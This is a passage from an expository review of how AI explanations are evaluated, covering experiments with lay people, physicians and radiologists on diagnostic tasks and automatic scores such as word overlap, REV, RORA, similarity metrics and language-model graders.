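In medicine, researchers can test explanations on doctors, who can compare an AI's reasons with their training while doing something close to their own job. An explanation may tell specialists nothing new even if it helps crowdworkers, or be useful to specialists even if it confuses crowdworkers. Such tests are rare. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) cite surveys in which about 20% of evaluations of explanations involved users at all, and about 5% had real users do a real task.

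Most medical experiments use written cases, which makes the task partly artificial. Someone has already chosen the case and selected the findings that matter. The doctor can't examine the patient, ask a question, order a test or wait a week to see what changes. No patient suffers if the answer is wrong, and the experimenter decides how often the AI makes mistakes. But the right answers are known and many doctors can judge the same cases, which is hard to arrange in a clinic.

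### Skin photographs

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of explanation on lay people and primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. After a short lesson on warning signs such as asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours, each of the 623 lay people judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. An image classifier made the predictions, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right about ten and wrong about two for each person.

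One group saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. The other groups saw the prediction with a heat map of the influential regions, with three similar photographs that had the same diagnosis, or with a few bullet points of text. Some people in each group judged every photograph alone, then judged it again after seeing the AI's output. The rest saw the output from the start and later reconsidered with the output hidden.

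GPT-4V, a 2023 model from OpenAI that can read images, wrote the text. Xu and colleagues gave it the photograph and the classifier's prediction and told it to explain why this was the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its prediction, so all of the text was bogus in the sense of the Eurovision experiment. They also told it to list only signs it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made the text sound more confident.

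The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, once people had seen the AI's output. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Shown with the photograph | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, overall | Doctors, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 (2.3 to 7.3) | +25.8 (16.8 to 34.9) |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.1) | +21.6 (12.7 to 30.5) |
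| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 (3.9 to 8.7) | +21.0 (11.2 to 30.7) |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 (5.3 to 10.1) | +17.7 (9.0 to 26.4) |

Among lay people, text explanations produced both the largest gain in accuracy when the prediction was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so losing accuracy on a wrong prediction meant accepting it. People who read the text accepted 13.4 percentage points more of the right predictions and 21.1 points more of the wrong ones, which made them nearly 8 points worse at telling the two apart. People who saw only the prediction became 6 points worse. The text therefore mainly increased acceptance.

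Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding text improved people's results when the prediction was right and worsened them when it was wrong, but either difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence for the combined effect, as the gap between people's results on right and wrong predictions was 11.3 points wider with text (1.0 to 21.6).

Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding a text explanation raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a classifier that was wrong more than about 42% of the time, text explanations would lower their overall accuracy. Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people stopped making. Across all four groups, the AI's help reduced false alarms, raising accuracy on ordinary moles by 11.1 points, but people missed about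 as many melanomas as before, with accuracy on those rising by only 0.5 points (−1.2 to 2.3).

One misleading explanation concerned a harmless but irregular mole that the classifier had called melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person can see from the photograph that this is roughly true. But harmless irregular moles can also be asymmetrical, so seeing the asymmetry doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

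### Poor explanations

Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The preprint by Xu and colleagues has no measure of vagueness. Its closest result uses ratings from three dermatologists, who scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and, separately, for informativeness. They called an explanation poor if its average on either was below 3.

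When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, text explanations raised lay people's accuracy about 9 points more than similar photographs did, and about 11 points more than heat maps did. When the explanations were good, the three kinds did not clearly differ. Lay people apparently noticed when a heat map or a set of similar photographs was unhelpful more readily than when a text was.

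That is a weaker claim than saying that people prefer vague text. The preprint's estimates imply that, when the prediction was right, poor text raised accuracy by roughly 10 points more than good text. But Xu and colleagues did not test this difference, and the poor and good texts accompanied different photographs, some of which may have left more room for improvement.

### Were the doctors protected by their training?

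The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, drawn from 34 skin conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first for 11.5% of photographs, and seeing the AI's predictions raised this by about 21 percentage points. Text explanations helped them least. They scored 8.1 points lower with text than with the prediction alone, but this difference could be due to chance (the interval runs from 20.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher).

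The AI's wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. This is hard to judge because the doctors started at 11.5% accuracy, which can't fall by 21 points. A doctor who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis also gets the same score. Counting how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been more informative.

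The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and compared the share of each group that was "deferential", meaning right only when the AI was right. After statistical adjustment, the share was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors (0.4 to 13.0). But this measure also depends on skill. When the AI is wrong on two cases, a doctor who ignores it and is right 11.5% of the time has about a 78% chance of getting both wrong, and will usually count as deferential. Students may have counted as deferential more often simply because they knew less.

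An earlier experiment suggests that doctors can be misled even when their accuracy without AI is higher. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, much as the lender's model relied on postcodes.

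| | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps marked the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, so they could have shown clinicians that it was relying on something irrelevant. The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (−2.7 to 7.2), a range that includes no benefit. These models were simpler than current ones and the explanations were not text, but the clinicians still followed bad advice in their own field.

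### Who decides first

Xu and colleagues recommend that people commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead researcher's department, describes particularly strong deference among physicians who saw the AI's text first. The data are less clear, because the share of deferential doctors was 12 points higher when the text came first, but the interval ran from −4 to 29. Final accuracy hardly depended on the order. It was 0.5 points higher for lay people who decided first (−1.7 to 2.6) and 2.0 points lower for doctors who did (−9.1 to 5.0).

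The 2026 experiment by Spillner and colleagues showed that deciding first doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. It may still be good practice, since it makes a doctor think about the case.

### Radiology cases

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that found a clearer benefit from text. The experiment recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of experience, and each diagnosed the same 20 cases. The cases came from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had about 55 words of description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

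Twenty-four radiologists had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which had received the same descriptions and images:

- 24 saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- 30 saw a list of five possible diagnoses, the likeliest first, each with a short justification
- 23 saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a painful mass in an eye that had been blind for years, along with masses in her liver. She had melanoma of the eye. GPT-4's list began with metastatic carcinoma, a different cancer that can spread in a similar way. The step-by-step text connected the years of blindness with a long-standing eye disease and named melanoma of the eye. The written case description stated that scans had revealed the masses, so the radiologists did not have to find them.

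| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning also beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being better at recognising GPT-4's mistakes when they could read its reasoning. The radiologists rated the three kinds of help as about equally useful.

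The figures on how often radiologists followed GPT-4 only partly support that account.

| GPT-4's output | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

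Radiologists who read a list of five possible diagnoses followed its wrong first choice far more often than the other groups followed a wrong diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. They also followed right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning contained an error as when it didn't, which suggests they weren't checking the steps carefully.

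Much of the 7.2-point advantage over the diagnosis alone may come from GPT-4's more accurate diagnoses rather than its explanations. When asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. If 90% of radiologists followed the extra correct diagnosis, their average accuracy would rise by up to 4.5 points, or less if some of them would have solved that case anyway.

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether differences in GPT-4's accuracy between formats explained the advantage of step-by-step reasoning. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage over both other formats. When they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. On those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8%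 with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. As they point out, this second check discards the cases where GPT-4's help could have mattered most, but those are also the cases where its answers differed between formats.

The comparison also depends on who was in each group. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage was 7.0 points over the diagnosis alone (−0.9 to 14.9) and 3.9 points over the list (−3.9 to 11.7). GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so anyone who copied all of its answers would have scored higher than the average radiologist who read and considered them.

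### Do the two experiments disagree?

Text did the most for radiologists and the least for primary care physicians. Part of the contrast comes from what the comparison groups saw. The radiologists' gain of 12.2 points is relative to colleagues without any AI, and the lay people's gain and loss are relative to their own earlier judgements. The fairest comparison in both experiments is between text and the AI's diagnosis alone:

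| Readers | Advantage of text over the diagnosis alone, in points |
|---|---|
| Lay people, skin photographs | +2.9 (−0.6 to 6.4) |
| Primary care physicians, skin photographs | −8.1 (−20.7 to 4.4) |
| Radiologists, radiology cases | +7.2 (0.3 to 14.2) |

The two results for doctors differ by 15.3 points. If the experiments are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 1 to about 30 points. The interval would include zero if GPT-4's extra right answer had contributed even 1 or 2 of the radiologists' 7.2 points, so the disagreement is less certain than the headlines suggest.

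The AI's error rate explains little of the difference in results, because a gap of a few percentage points could not turn a benefit into a harm. The AI was wrong in about 21% of the physicians' cases and in 20% to 25% of the radiologists' cases, excluding the list.

The experiments don't differ in whether the explanations cited visible findings, either. GPT-4V had instructions to cite only what was in the skin photograph, and the step-by-step radiology text cited findings from the case description and the scans, so readers could look up the evidence in both. Fok and Weld's account requires that readers be able to verify the answer. The irregular mole shows that finding a sign in the image isn't enough for this, because readers also need the medical training to know what else could cause the sign.

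That leaves expertise, which fits the pattern but has not had a clean test. The radiologists were specialists working in their own field. The physicians had an average of six years in practice and were naming skin diseases from single photographs, which they could rarely do unaided. Other studies of specialists give mixed results:

- *Dermatologists.* *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found that 76 dermatologists were right 79.9% of the time with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. Thirty-four of them improved and 20 got worse. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, had found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust.
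- *Neurosurgeons.* *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also had heat maps. The second increase was not significant.
- *Clinicians with different levels of experience.* Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experienced ones gained nothing significant.

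The last result suggests that more expertise doesn't always make explanations more useful. Explanations may be most useful to readers who know enough to judge the reasons but don't already know the answer. Lay people in the skin study knew too little to reject a wrong explanation, and the neurosurgeons may not have needed a heat map. This is a guess, because none of these studies gave the same cases and text to lay people, general doctors and specialists. The skin and radiology experiments also didn't include an empty or mismatched text, so they can't show how much of any effect came from having something to read.

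### Scoring sleep recordings

The study by Kraft and colleagues used real recordings instead of written cases. Eight sleep-medicine professionals marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count when diagnosing disorders such as sleep apnoea. Each worked through about twelve hours of recordings, marking some by hand, some with an AI that showed only its proposed arousals, and some with a transparent version. The transparent version also showed charts of the signals that had most influenced each proposal, the AI's confidence, and the threshold it used. The professionals had the AI's help either from the start or afterwards, to check their own marks.

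The professionals identified individual arousals best when they used the transparent version as a later check. Their median performance improved by about 30% more than with the version that gave no explanation. Checking afterwards took longer, and most preferred to have help from the start. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

These results come from only eight people, and the explanations were charts. The transparent version also showed confidence scores, so the improvement can't be credited to the explanations alone. In the main comparison, the researchers scored answers by the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI. Experts often disagree about what counts as an arousal, so a professional who deferred to the AI could score higher without becoming better at recognising disturbed sleep.

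In this task, the professionals could check the AI's marks against the original evidence, which usually isn't possible with written cases. The researchers had set the AI to miss as few arousals as possible, even if that meant false alarms. The professionals then had to remove the false alarms, which they could do by inspecting the recording at each marked moment.

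## Scores computed from the text: word overlap, similarity and ratings

Many researchers calculate a score from the explanation itself instead of running experiments on people, and treat a high score as a sign of a good explanation. Some scores count the words that the explanation shares with the input. Others compare it with a human-written explanation, or average the ratings that people or language models give it. Such a score can replace an experiment only if explanations that score higher also give people more help in predicting or checking the model.

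### Word overlap with the input

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) studied whether a model's explanation can reveal that its answer is wrong. They mainly used InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. They called an explanation consistent if it supported the model's answer and factual if it agreed with the input.

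In a synthetic task, InstructGPT read short statements such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", then named the person who hangs out with a student. When it answered first and explained afterwards, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent but only 51.6% were factual. Whether an explanation was factual was a good guide to whether the answer was right, with the two matching in 89.6% of cases.

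A program can check these explanations exactly, because each of their two sentences should appear word for word in the input. Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers and took the first one whose explanation passed. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

Explanations of ordinary text rarely copy the input word for word, so for a set of reading questions Ye and Durrett used word overlap instead. For a sentence E in the explanation and the paragraphs P of the input:

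score(E) = the largest value, over all paragraphs P, of (words of E that occur in P ÷ words of E)

score(explanation) = the smallest score(E) among its sentences

For each sentence, the formula takes the largest value across the paragraphs, because one paragraph is enough to support a sentence. It then takes the smallest of those values across the sentences, because one false sentence makes the explanation false.

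One question is how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. According to one paragraph, *Seito Shokun!* is Shōji's best-known work, and according to another, its chapters filled 24 volumes. (The question is loosely worded, since 24 is the number of volumes, not chapters.) A misleading paragraph about a different title contains the number 64. InstructGPT's explanation was that Shōji's most famous manga is *Seito Shokun!* and that it has 64 chapters, and its answer was 64. The table leaves out punctuation, possessive endings and the words "first" and "second".

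| Sentence | Words found in the best-matching paragraph | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yōko Shōji's most famous manga is Seito Shokun | Yōko, Shōji, manga, is, Seito, Shokun | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Seito Shokun has 64 chapters (false) | Seito, Shokun, chapters | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Seito Shokun has 24 chapters (true) | Seito, Shokun, 24, chapters | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Any sentence copied from the input | All of them | 1 |

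The misleading paragraph matches only two words of the false sentence, "64" and "chapters", so it doesn't raise the score. The explanation scores 0.60 with the false sentence and 0.75 with the true one. This order is right, but it depends on a single word. An irrelevant sentence copied from the input would score higher than both.

The score also ignores word order. If the input states that Christopher agrees with Kevin, the explanation "Kevin agrees with Christopher" scores 1. A good explanation can also score very low. In another of Ye and Durrett's tasks, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a toddler followed by a woman in a wheelchair, and the second calls her the toddler's grandmother. The correct explanation is that "the woman may not be his grandmother". Only one of its seven words, "woman", occurs in the first sentence, so it scores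 0.14.

### Adjusting the model's confidence

Ye and Durrett used the overlap score to correct InstructGPT's confidence:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

p is the list of probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, and v is the overlap score. The numbers in W and b come from a few dozen extra examples with known answers. The softmax function turns the result into probabilities. If answers with low overlap tended to be wrong in the extra examples, a low v reduces the probability of the model's original answer and may make another answer the most probable.

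On the task with the toddler, this correction raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5% with 128 labelled examples. The same correction without v reached 65.4%, so most of the gain did not come from the explanations. With only 32 examples, adding v made no difference.

On the reading questions, the correction changed only the model's confidence, so that a system could decline to answer when confidence was low. Ye and Durrett plotted accuracy against the share of questions answered and measured the area under the curve. With 64 labelled examples, the area rose from 64.4 to 68.8 out of 100, and it varied by about 3 points with the choice of examples.

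Ye and Durrett call overlap "a weak signal of explanation correctness". It approximates whether the text is grounded in the input, not whether it is connected to the decision. The lender's sentence about a repayment of a quarter of the applicant's income would overlap well with an application that lists both figures, even though only the postcode affected the decision. Overlap also doesn't measure whether an explanation helps a reader. In these experiments a program used the scores, and nobody tested whether the explanations helped people. Ye and Durrett warn that such fluent explanations may deceive users into believing wrong answers.

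### Explanations that only restate the answer

A sentence copied from the input has perfect overlap but gives the reader no new information. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) designed the score in *REV* to address this problem. In one of their examples, the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is the refrigerator. "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" sounds like an explanation but only combines the question and the answer.

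REV measures how much an explanation r adds to such a restatement b when a model predicts the answer y:

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

The evaluators g and g′ are two language models, both trained on questions with human-written explanations. Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5 after reading the restatement, and g gives it 0.8 after also reading the explanation. REV is log(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.47. REV would be 0 if the explanation left the probability at 0.5, and about −0.51 if it lowered the probability to 0.3.

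For 230 questions, crowdworkers judged whether each explanation justified the answer and how much information it added. REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as the crowdworkers. But it barely distinguished explanations of right answers from those of wrong ones. Reasoning text from GPT-3 averaged 0.92 and text from Google's LaMDA 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV doesn't account for whether an explanation is true, and that a well-argued case for a wrong answer can score highly.

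Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, identified another weakness. The restatement already contains the answer, so g′ may predict it with near certainty and leave the explanation nothing to add. Their own score, RORA, compares predictions made with the explanation and without it, after training the evaluator to disregard words that merely give the answer away:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The words it relies on most are probably giveaways, because a model this simple can't follow the reasoning.
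2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, which produces altered copies of the explanations.
3. The evaluator trains on all the copies, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in some copies but not in others.

Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on yes/no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. For that question, the human-written explanation is that Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The table gives average scores over the whole test set. The last column shows RORA's comparison without the three steps.

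| Explanation | RORA | REV | RORA without the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts written by people | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.121 |
| The same facts plus a statement of the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.673 |
| Restatement of the question and answer | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.505 |
| Statement of the answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | 0.673 |

REV scores were lowest for the informative facts and highest for "The answer is True". REV did much better on multiple-choice questions, where it averaged 0.284 for human-written explanations and 0.013 for restatements. RORA gave the informative explanations the highest scores in both tasks.

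RORA also matched human ratings more closely than REV did. Crowdworkers rated whether explanations from four language models supported the answer and how much new information they added. RORA's correlation with these ratings was 0.36, and REV's was 0.05. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ratings, so RORA is more reliable for comparing models than for judging one explanation. Like REV, RORA does not test whether the facts are true, so an explanation that invents a convincing fact can score well.

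### Similarity to a human-written explanation

Another common method compares the model's explanation with a reference, which is an explanation that a person wrote for the same item. BLEU counts the words and short phrases the two share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of their words, so a synonym can count as a match. Sun used both in the 2026 thesis, noting that earlier work treats similarity to human explanations as a sign of how plausible users will find an explanation.

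Scoring an explanation by its similarity to reference explanations only makes sense if the references are good. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) examined two collections of crowdworkers' explanations for the same commonsense questions: CoS-E, which contains short remarks, and ECQA, which explains why the right option is right and why the others are wrong. On 120 questions, annotators found useful background knowledge in 85.8% of ECQA's explanations but only 30.0% of CoS-E's.

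Sun and colleagues then wrote restatements of the question and answer, and asked people which text they would use to explain the answer to someone without the background knowledge. People chose ECQA's explanation over the restatement in 73% of cases. For CoS-E, they rejected both texts in 92% of cases. One of the researchers classified 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand and found that 88% added no background knowledge. For example, the explanation of why a cheap book would be found in a discount store was "discount shop retail shop". A model that closely imitated these references would get a high similarity score even though its output explained almost nothing.

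The annotators' judgements also depended on what each explanation was compared with. When Sun and colleagues compared the same two collections with explanations from T5, a small Google language model, annotators found background knowledge in about 63% of ECQA's explanations and 46% of CoS-E's. ECQA's figure fell by 23 points and CoS-E's rose by 16, although the texts had not changed. T5's explanations did worse than the human-written ones in both comparisons.

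Good references don't solve the whole problem, because a question can have many good explanations with few words in common. A bad explanation can also be nearly identical to the reference. For example, the incorrect sentence "Seito Shokun has 64 chapters" shares four of its five words with the correct one.

Similarity scores agree only weakly with people's ratings. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Kayser and colleagues (2021) in which the best of ten scores had a rank correlation of 0.29 with ratings of free-text explanations. In another, by Clinciu and colleagues (2021), the best of eleven scores reached 0.39. People's ratings of the same explanations for clarity and informativeness correlated with each other at 0.82, so low agreement among people can't explain the weak results.

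Schuff and colleagues also ran their own study on systems that answer questions from Wikipedia and pick out supporting sentences as the explanation. Seventy-five crowdworkers rated ten systems from a public leaderboard and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. The correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the ratings fell over time, from moderately positive to around zero or below. Schuff and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. This explanation is plausible, but ten systems spread over several years are too few to rule out chance.

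Similarity scores and human ratings still disagree for newer models. *Vichara* (2026) compared explanations of predicted judgments in Indian appeal cases. Qwen2.5-7B's explanations had higher similarity scores, but legal experts rated GPT-4o mini's more highly.

### Scores compared with people's answers

Agreement with ratings would not be enough anyway, since people can rate an explanation highly and learn nothing from it. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, compared scores with what people did. Five people answered each question, read an explanation from GPT-3 or one of two T5 models, and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer before and after, and sorted the explanations into three groups:

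| Group | Before reading | After reading | Yes/no questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Wrong | Right | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Not useful | Right or wrong | Wrong | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Unsure | Right | Right | 47.2% | 29.9% |

Similarity to a reference was almost unrelated to these groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association for BERTScore was 0.041 for the yes/no questions and 0.055 for the science questions.

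The accuracy of the model that wrote the explanation was also a poor guide to whether the explanation was useful. T5-Large answered 67% of the yes/no questions correctly and GPT-3 only 60%, but 20.3% of GPT-3's explanations were useful, compared with 15.1% of T5-Large's. For individual questions, Joshi and colleagues measured the association between a correct model answer and a useful explanation with Theil's U, the share of uncertainty about one variable that knowing the other removes. It was 0.035 for the yes/no questions, which they describe as close to no association. This description understates the association, because Theil's U is much smaller than a correlation coefficient for the same data. By a standard approximation, 0.035 here corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which is weak but real, as one would expect if explanations of wrong answers tend to mislead.

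Joshi and colleagues also had people judge eight properties of the explanations, including grammar, factual accuracy, conciseness and new information. No single property or pair was enough to identify the useful explanations. A combination of six was associated with usefulness, but it raised the odds by only about 15%. The two properties left out were whether the explanation supported the model's answer, which doesn't help when the answer is wrong, and whether it was free of irrelevant made-up details.

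One explanation in the "useful" group shows that this measure may depend little on whether an explanation is true. The question was whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s. The explanation dated the movement to the late 1600s and gave the wrong year for Capone's birth. The wrong dates still implied that the movement began before Capone was born, and people changed their answer from no to the correct yes.

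The three groups are also rough. "Not useful" combines people who were wrong throughout with people whom the explanation misled. Some people in the "useful" group might have corrected themselves on a second look even without the explanation, which the study can't rule out because no group answered twice without one. The study measured whether an explanation helped people answer the question, so an explanation could count as useful without revealing anything about the model.

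The score that tracked usefulness best, GEN-U, compares how well a language model answers related questions with and without the explanation, instead of scoring the text itself. Joshi and colleagues built it after noticing that useful explanations also helped people with related questions, such as whether oranges can be bad for health after an explanation about fruits rich in vitamin C. Its association with usefulness to people was 0.227, again measured by Theil's U. Training T5-Large to raise this score increased the share of useful explanations from 15.1% to 17.0% and reduced the "not useful" share from 44.1% to 40.2%, but lowered accuracy by 2 points.

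### Asking people to rate the explanation

Ratings take less effort to collect than the results of a prediction or checking test, and researchers often use them to validate automatic scores. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, tested whether highly rated explanations were also more useful. They measured usefulness to BERT, a small language model they trained to classify answers as right or wrong, rather than to people. The explanations came from people and from two versions of GPT-2, one trained only to write explanations and the other trained to write explanations and classify answers at the same time.

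The table shows the results for commonsense questions with five options. Three of the researchers rated the explanations of 200 items. Without any explanation, BERT chose the right option 33.8% of the time.

| | Written by people | GPT-2, explaining only | GPT-2, explaining and classifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference (BERTScore) | – | 0.311 | 0.250 |
| Valid reasoning | 49.0% | 28.5% | 10.7% |
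| Factually correct | 59.3% | 44.3% | 33.3% |
| Adds new information | 17.3% | 12.6% | 21.1% |
| BERT's accuracy | 94.5% | 46.0% | 46.8% |

The first version's explanations were more similar to the references, and the raters found valid reasoning in more than twice as many of them. But the two sets helped BERT about equally. Kunz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the second version's made-up statements gave BERT useful hints. For example, one question asked how an archaeologist felt on seeing artefacts he knew were fake, and both explanations were about the option "painful memories". The first version's explanation was the sensible objection that painful memories are not a feeling. The second version's was "a person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person". This is nonsense as an explanation, but the word "embarrassed" might point a classifier towards a better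 option.

A person would probably gain nothing from that sentence, so the result doesn't show that ratings fail to reflect how much an explanation helps people. Even for BERT, the title overstates the finding, because human-written explanations received the best ratings for validity and accuracy and also led to by far the best performance. However, some of them gave the label away by calling an option incorrect.

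In the prediction tests by Hase and Bansal, ratings of an explanation did not predict whether participants would get the next answer right. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Scharrer and colleagues (2012) in which lay people read scientific arguments. They found easy arguments more convincing than difficult ones, and were more likely to underestimate the limits of their own knowledge after reading the easy ones. An easy-to-read explanation could therefore get a high rating while making its reader less cautious.

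Ratings sometimes match performance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered law-school admission questions with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Explanations from a language model received the highest ratings for clarity, trust and perceived understanding.

| Help given | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Prediction and its probabilities | 47.0% |
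| Prediction only | 48.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the right predictions and recovered from 47.5% of the wrong ones. This is a much better result than Fernandes and colleagues obtained with similar questions, where reasoning text raised people's trust but not their scores. But the result is weak evidence for ratings as a measure, because with only four kinds of help, the best-rated one would also be the most effective a quarter of the time by chance.

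A computed score can predict both ratings and performance if it reflects the reader's task. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculated how useful explanations would be to people navigating maps they could only partly see. Explanations with higher scores were rated more helpful and led to shorter paths. But these explanations gave guidance about a map, so the researchers could work out what a traveller needed to know. This is harder to work out for a loan officer reading free-text reasons.

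### Language models as graders

Many researchers now ask a language model to rate explanations. In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) tested this practice on 3,500 explanations of commonsense answers, each rated by five people on eight criteria. GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the majority human rating. Agreement was highest on whether an explanation contrasted the possible answers and lowest on whether it contained unnecessary information. The combined ratings of two people and a language model had a correlation of 0.83 with the full group's ratings, compared with 0.89 for three people. Brassard and colleagues advise against replacing human raters completely.

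High agreement between people's and language models' ratings may partly reflect shared superficial preferences. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations received higher ratings from both people (a correlation of 0.458) and language models (0.506). A shared preference for length could by itself produce a correlation of about 0.23 (0.458 × 0.506) between the two sets of ratings. People and models still ranked the kinds of explanation differently, agreeing only on the position of the baseline.

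Results are less encouraging where judging takes expertise. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) asked language models whether passages selected from European Court of Human Rights cases were sufficient to support the outcome. The models' agreement with a legal expert was at best "fair" by the usual convention, and different models often judged the same document differently. The test covered only 30 documents, too few for a reliable estimate.

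In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people, GPT-4o and a Mistral model to predict how a classifier would label an iris flower and then rate the explanation they had used. The researchers concluded that the models could assess explanations by rating them but were not ready to replace human judges. The explanations were lists of influential measurements and similar examples, so the result may not apply to free-text explanations.

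Some researchers test a grader by giving it explanations they have deliberately made worse. In *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026), a Qwen model judged whether explanations were useful. It accepted the vast majority, but fewer after the researchers replaced parts of them with generic text. This shows that the grader can detect vague writing, but it might still accept a bogus explanation that is specific and fluent.

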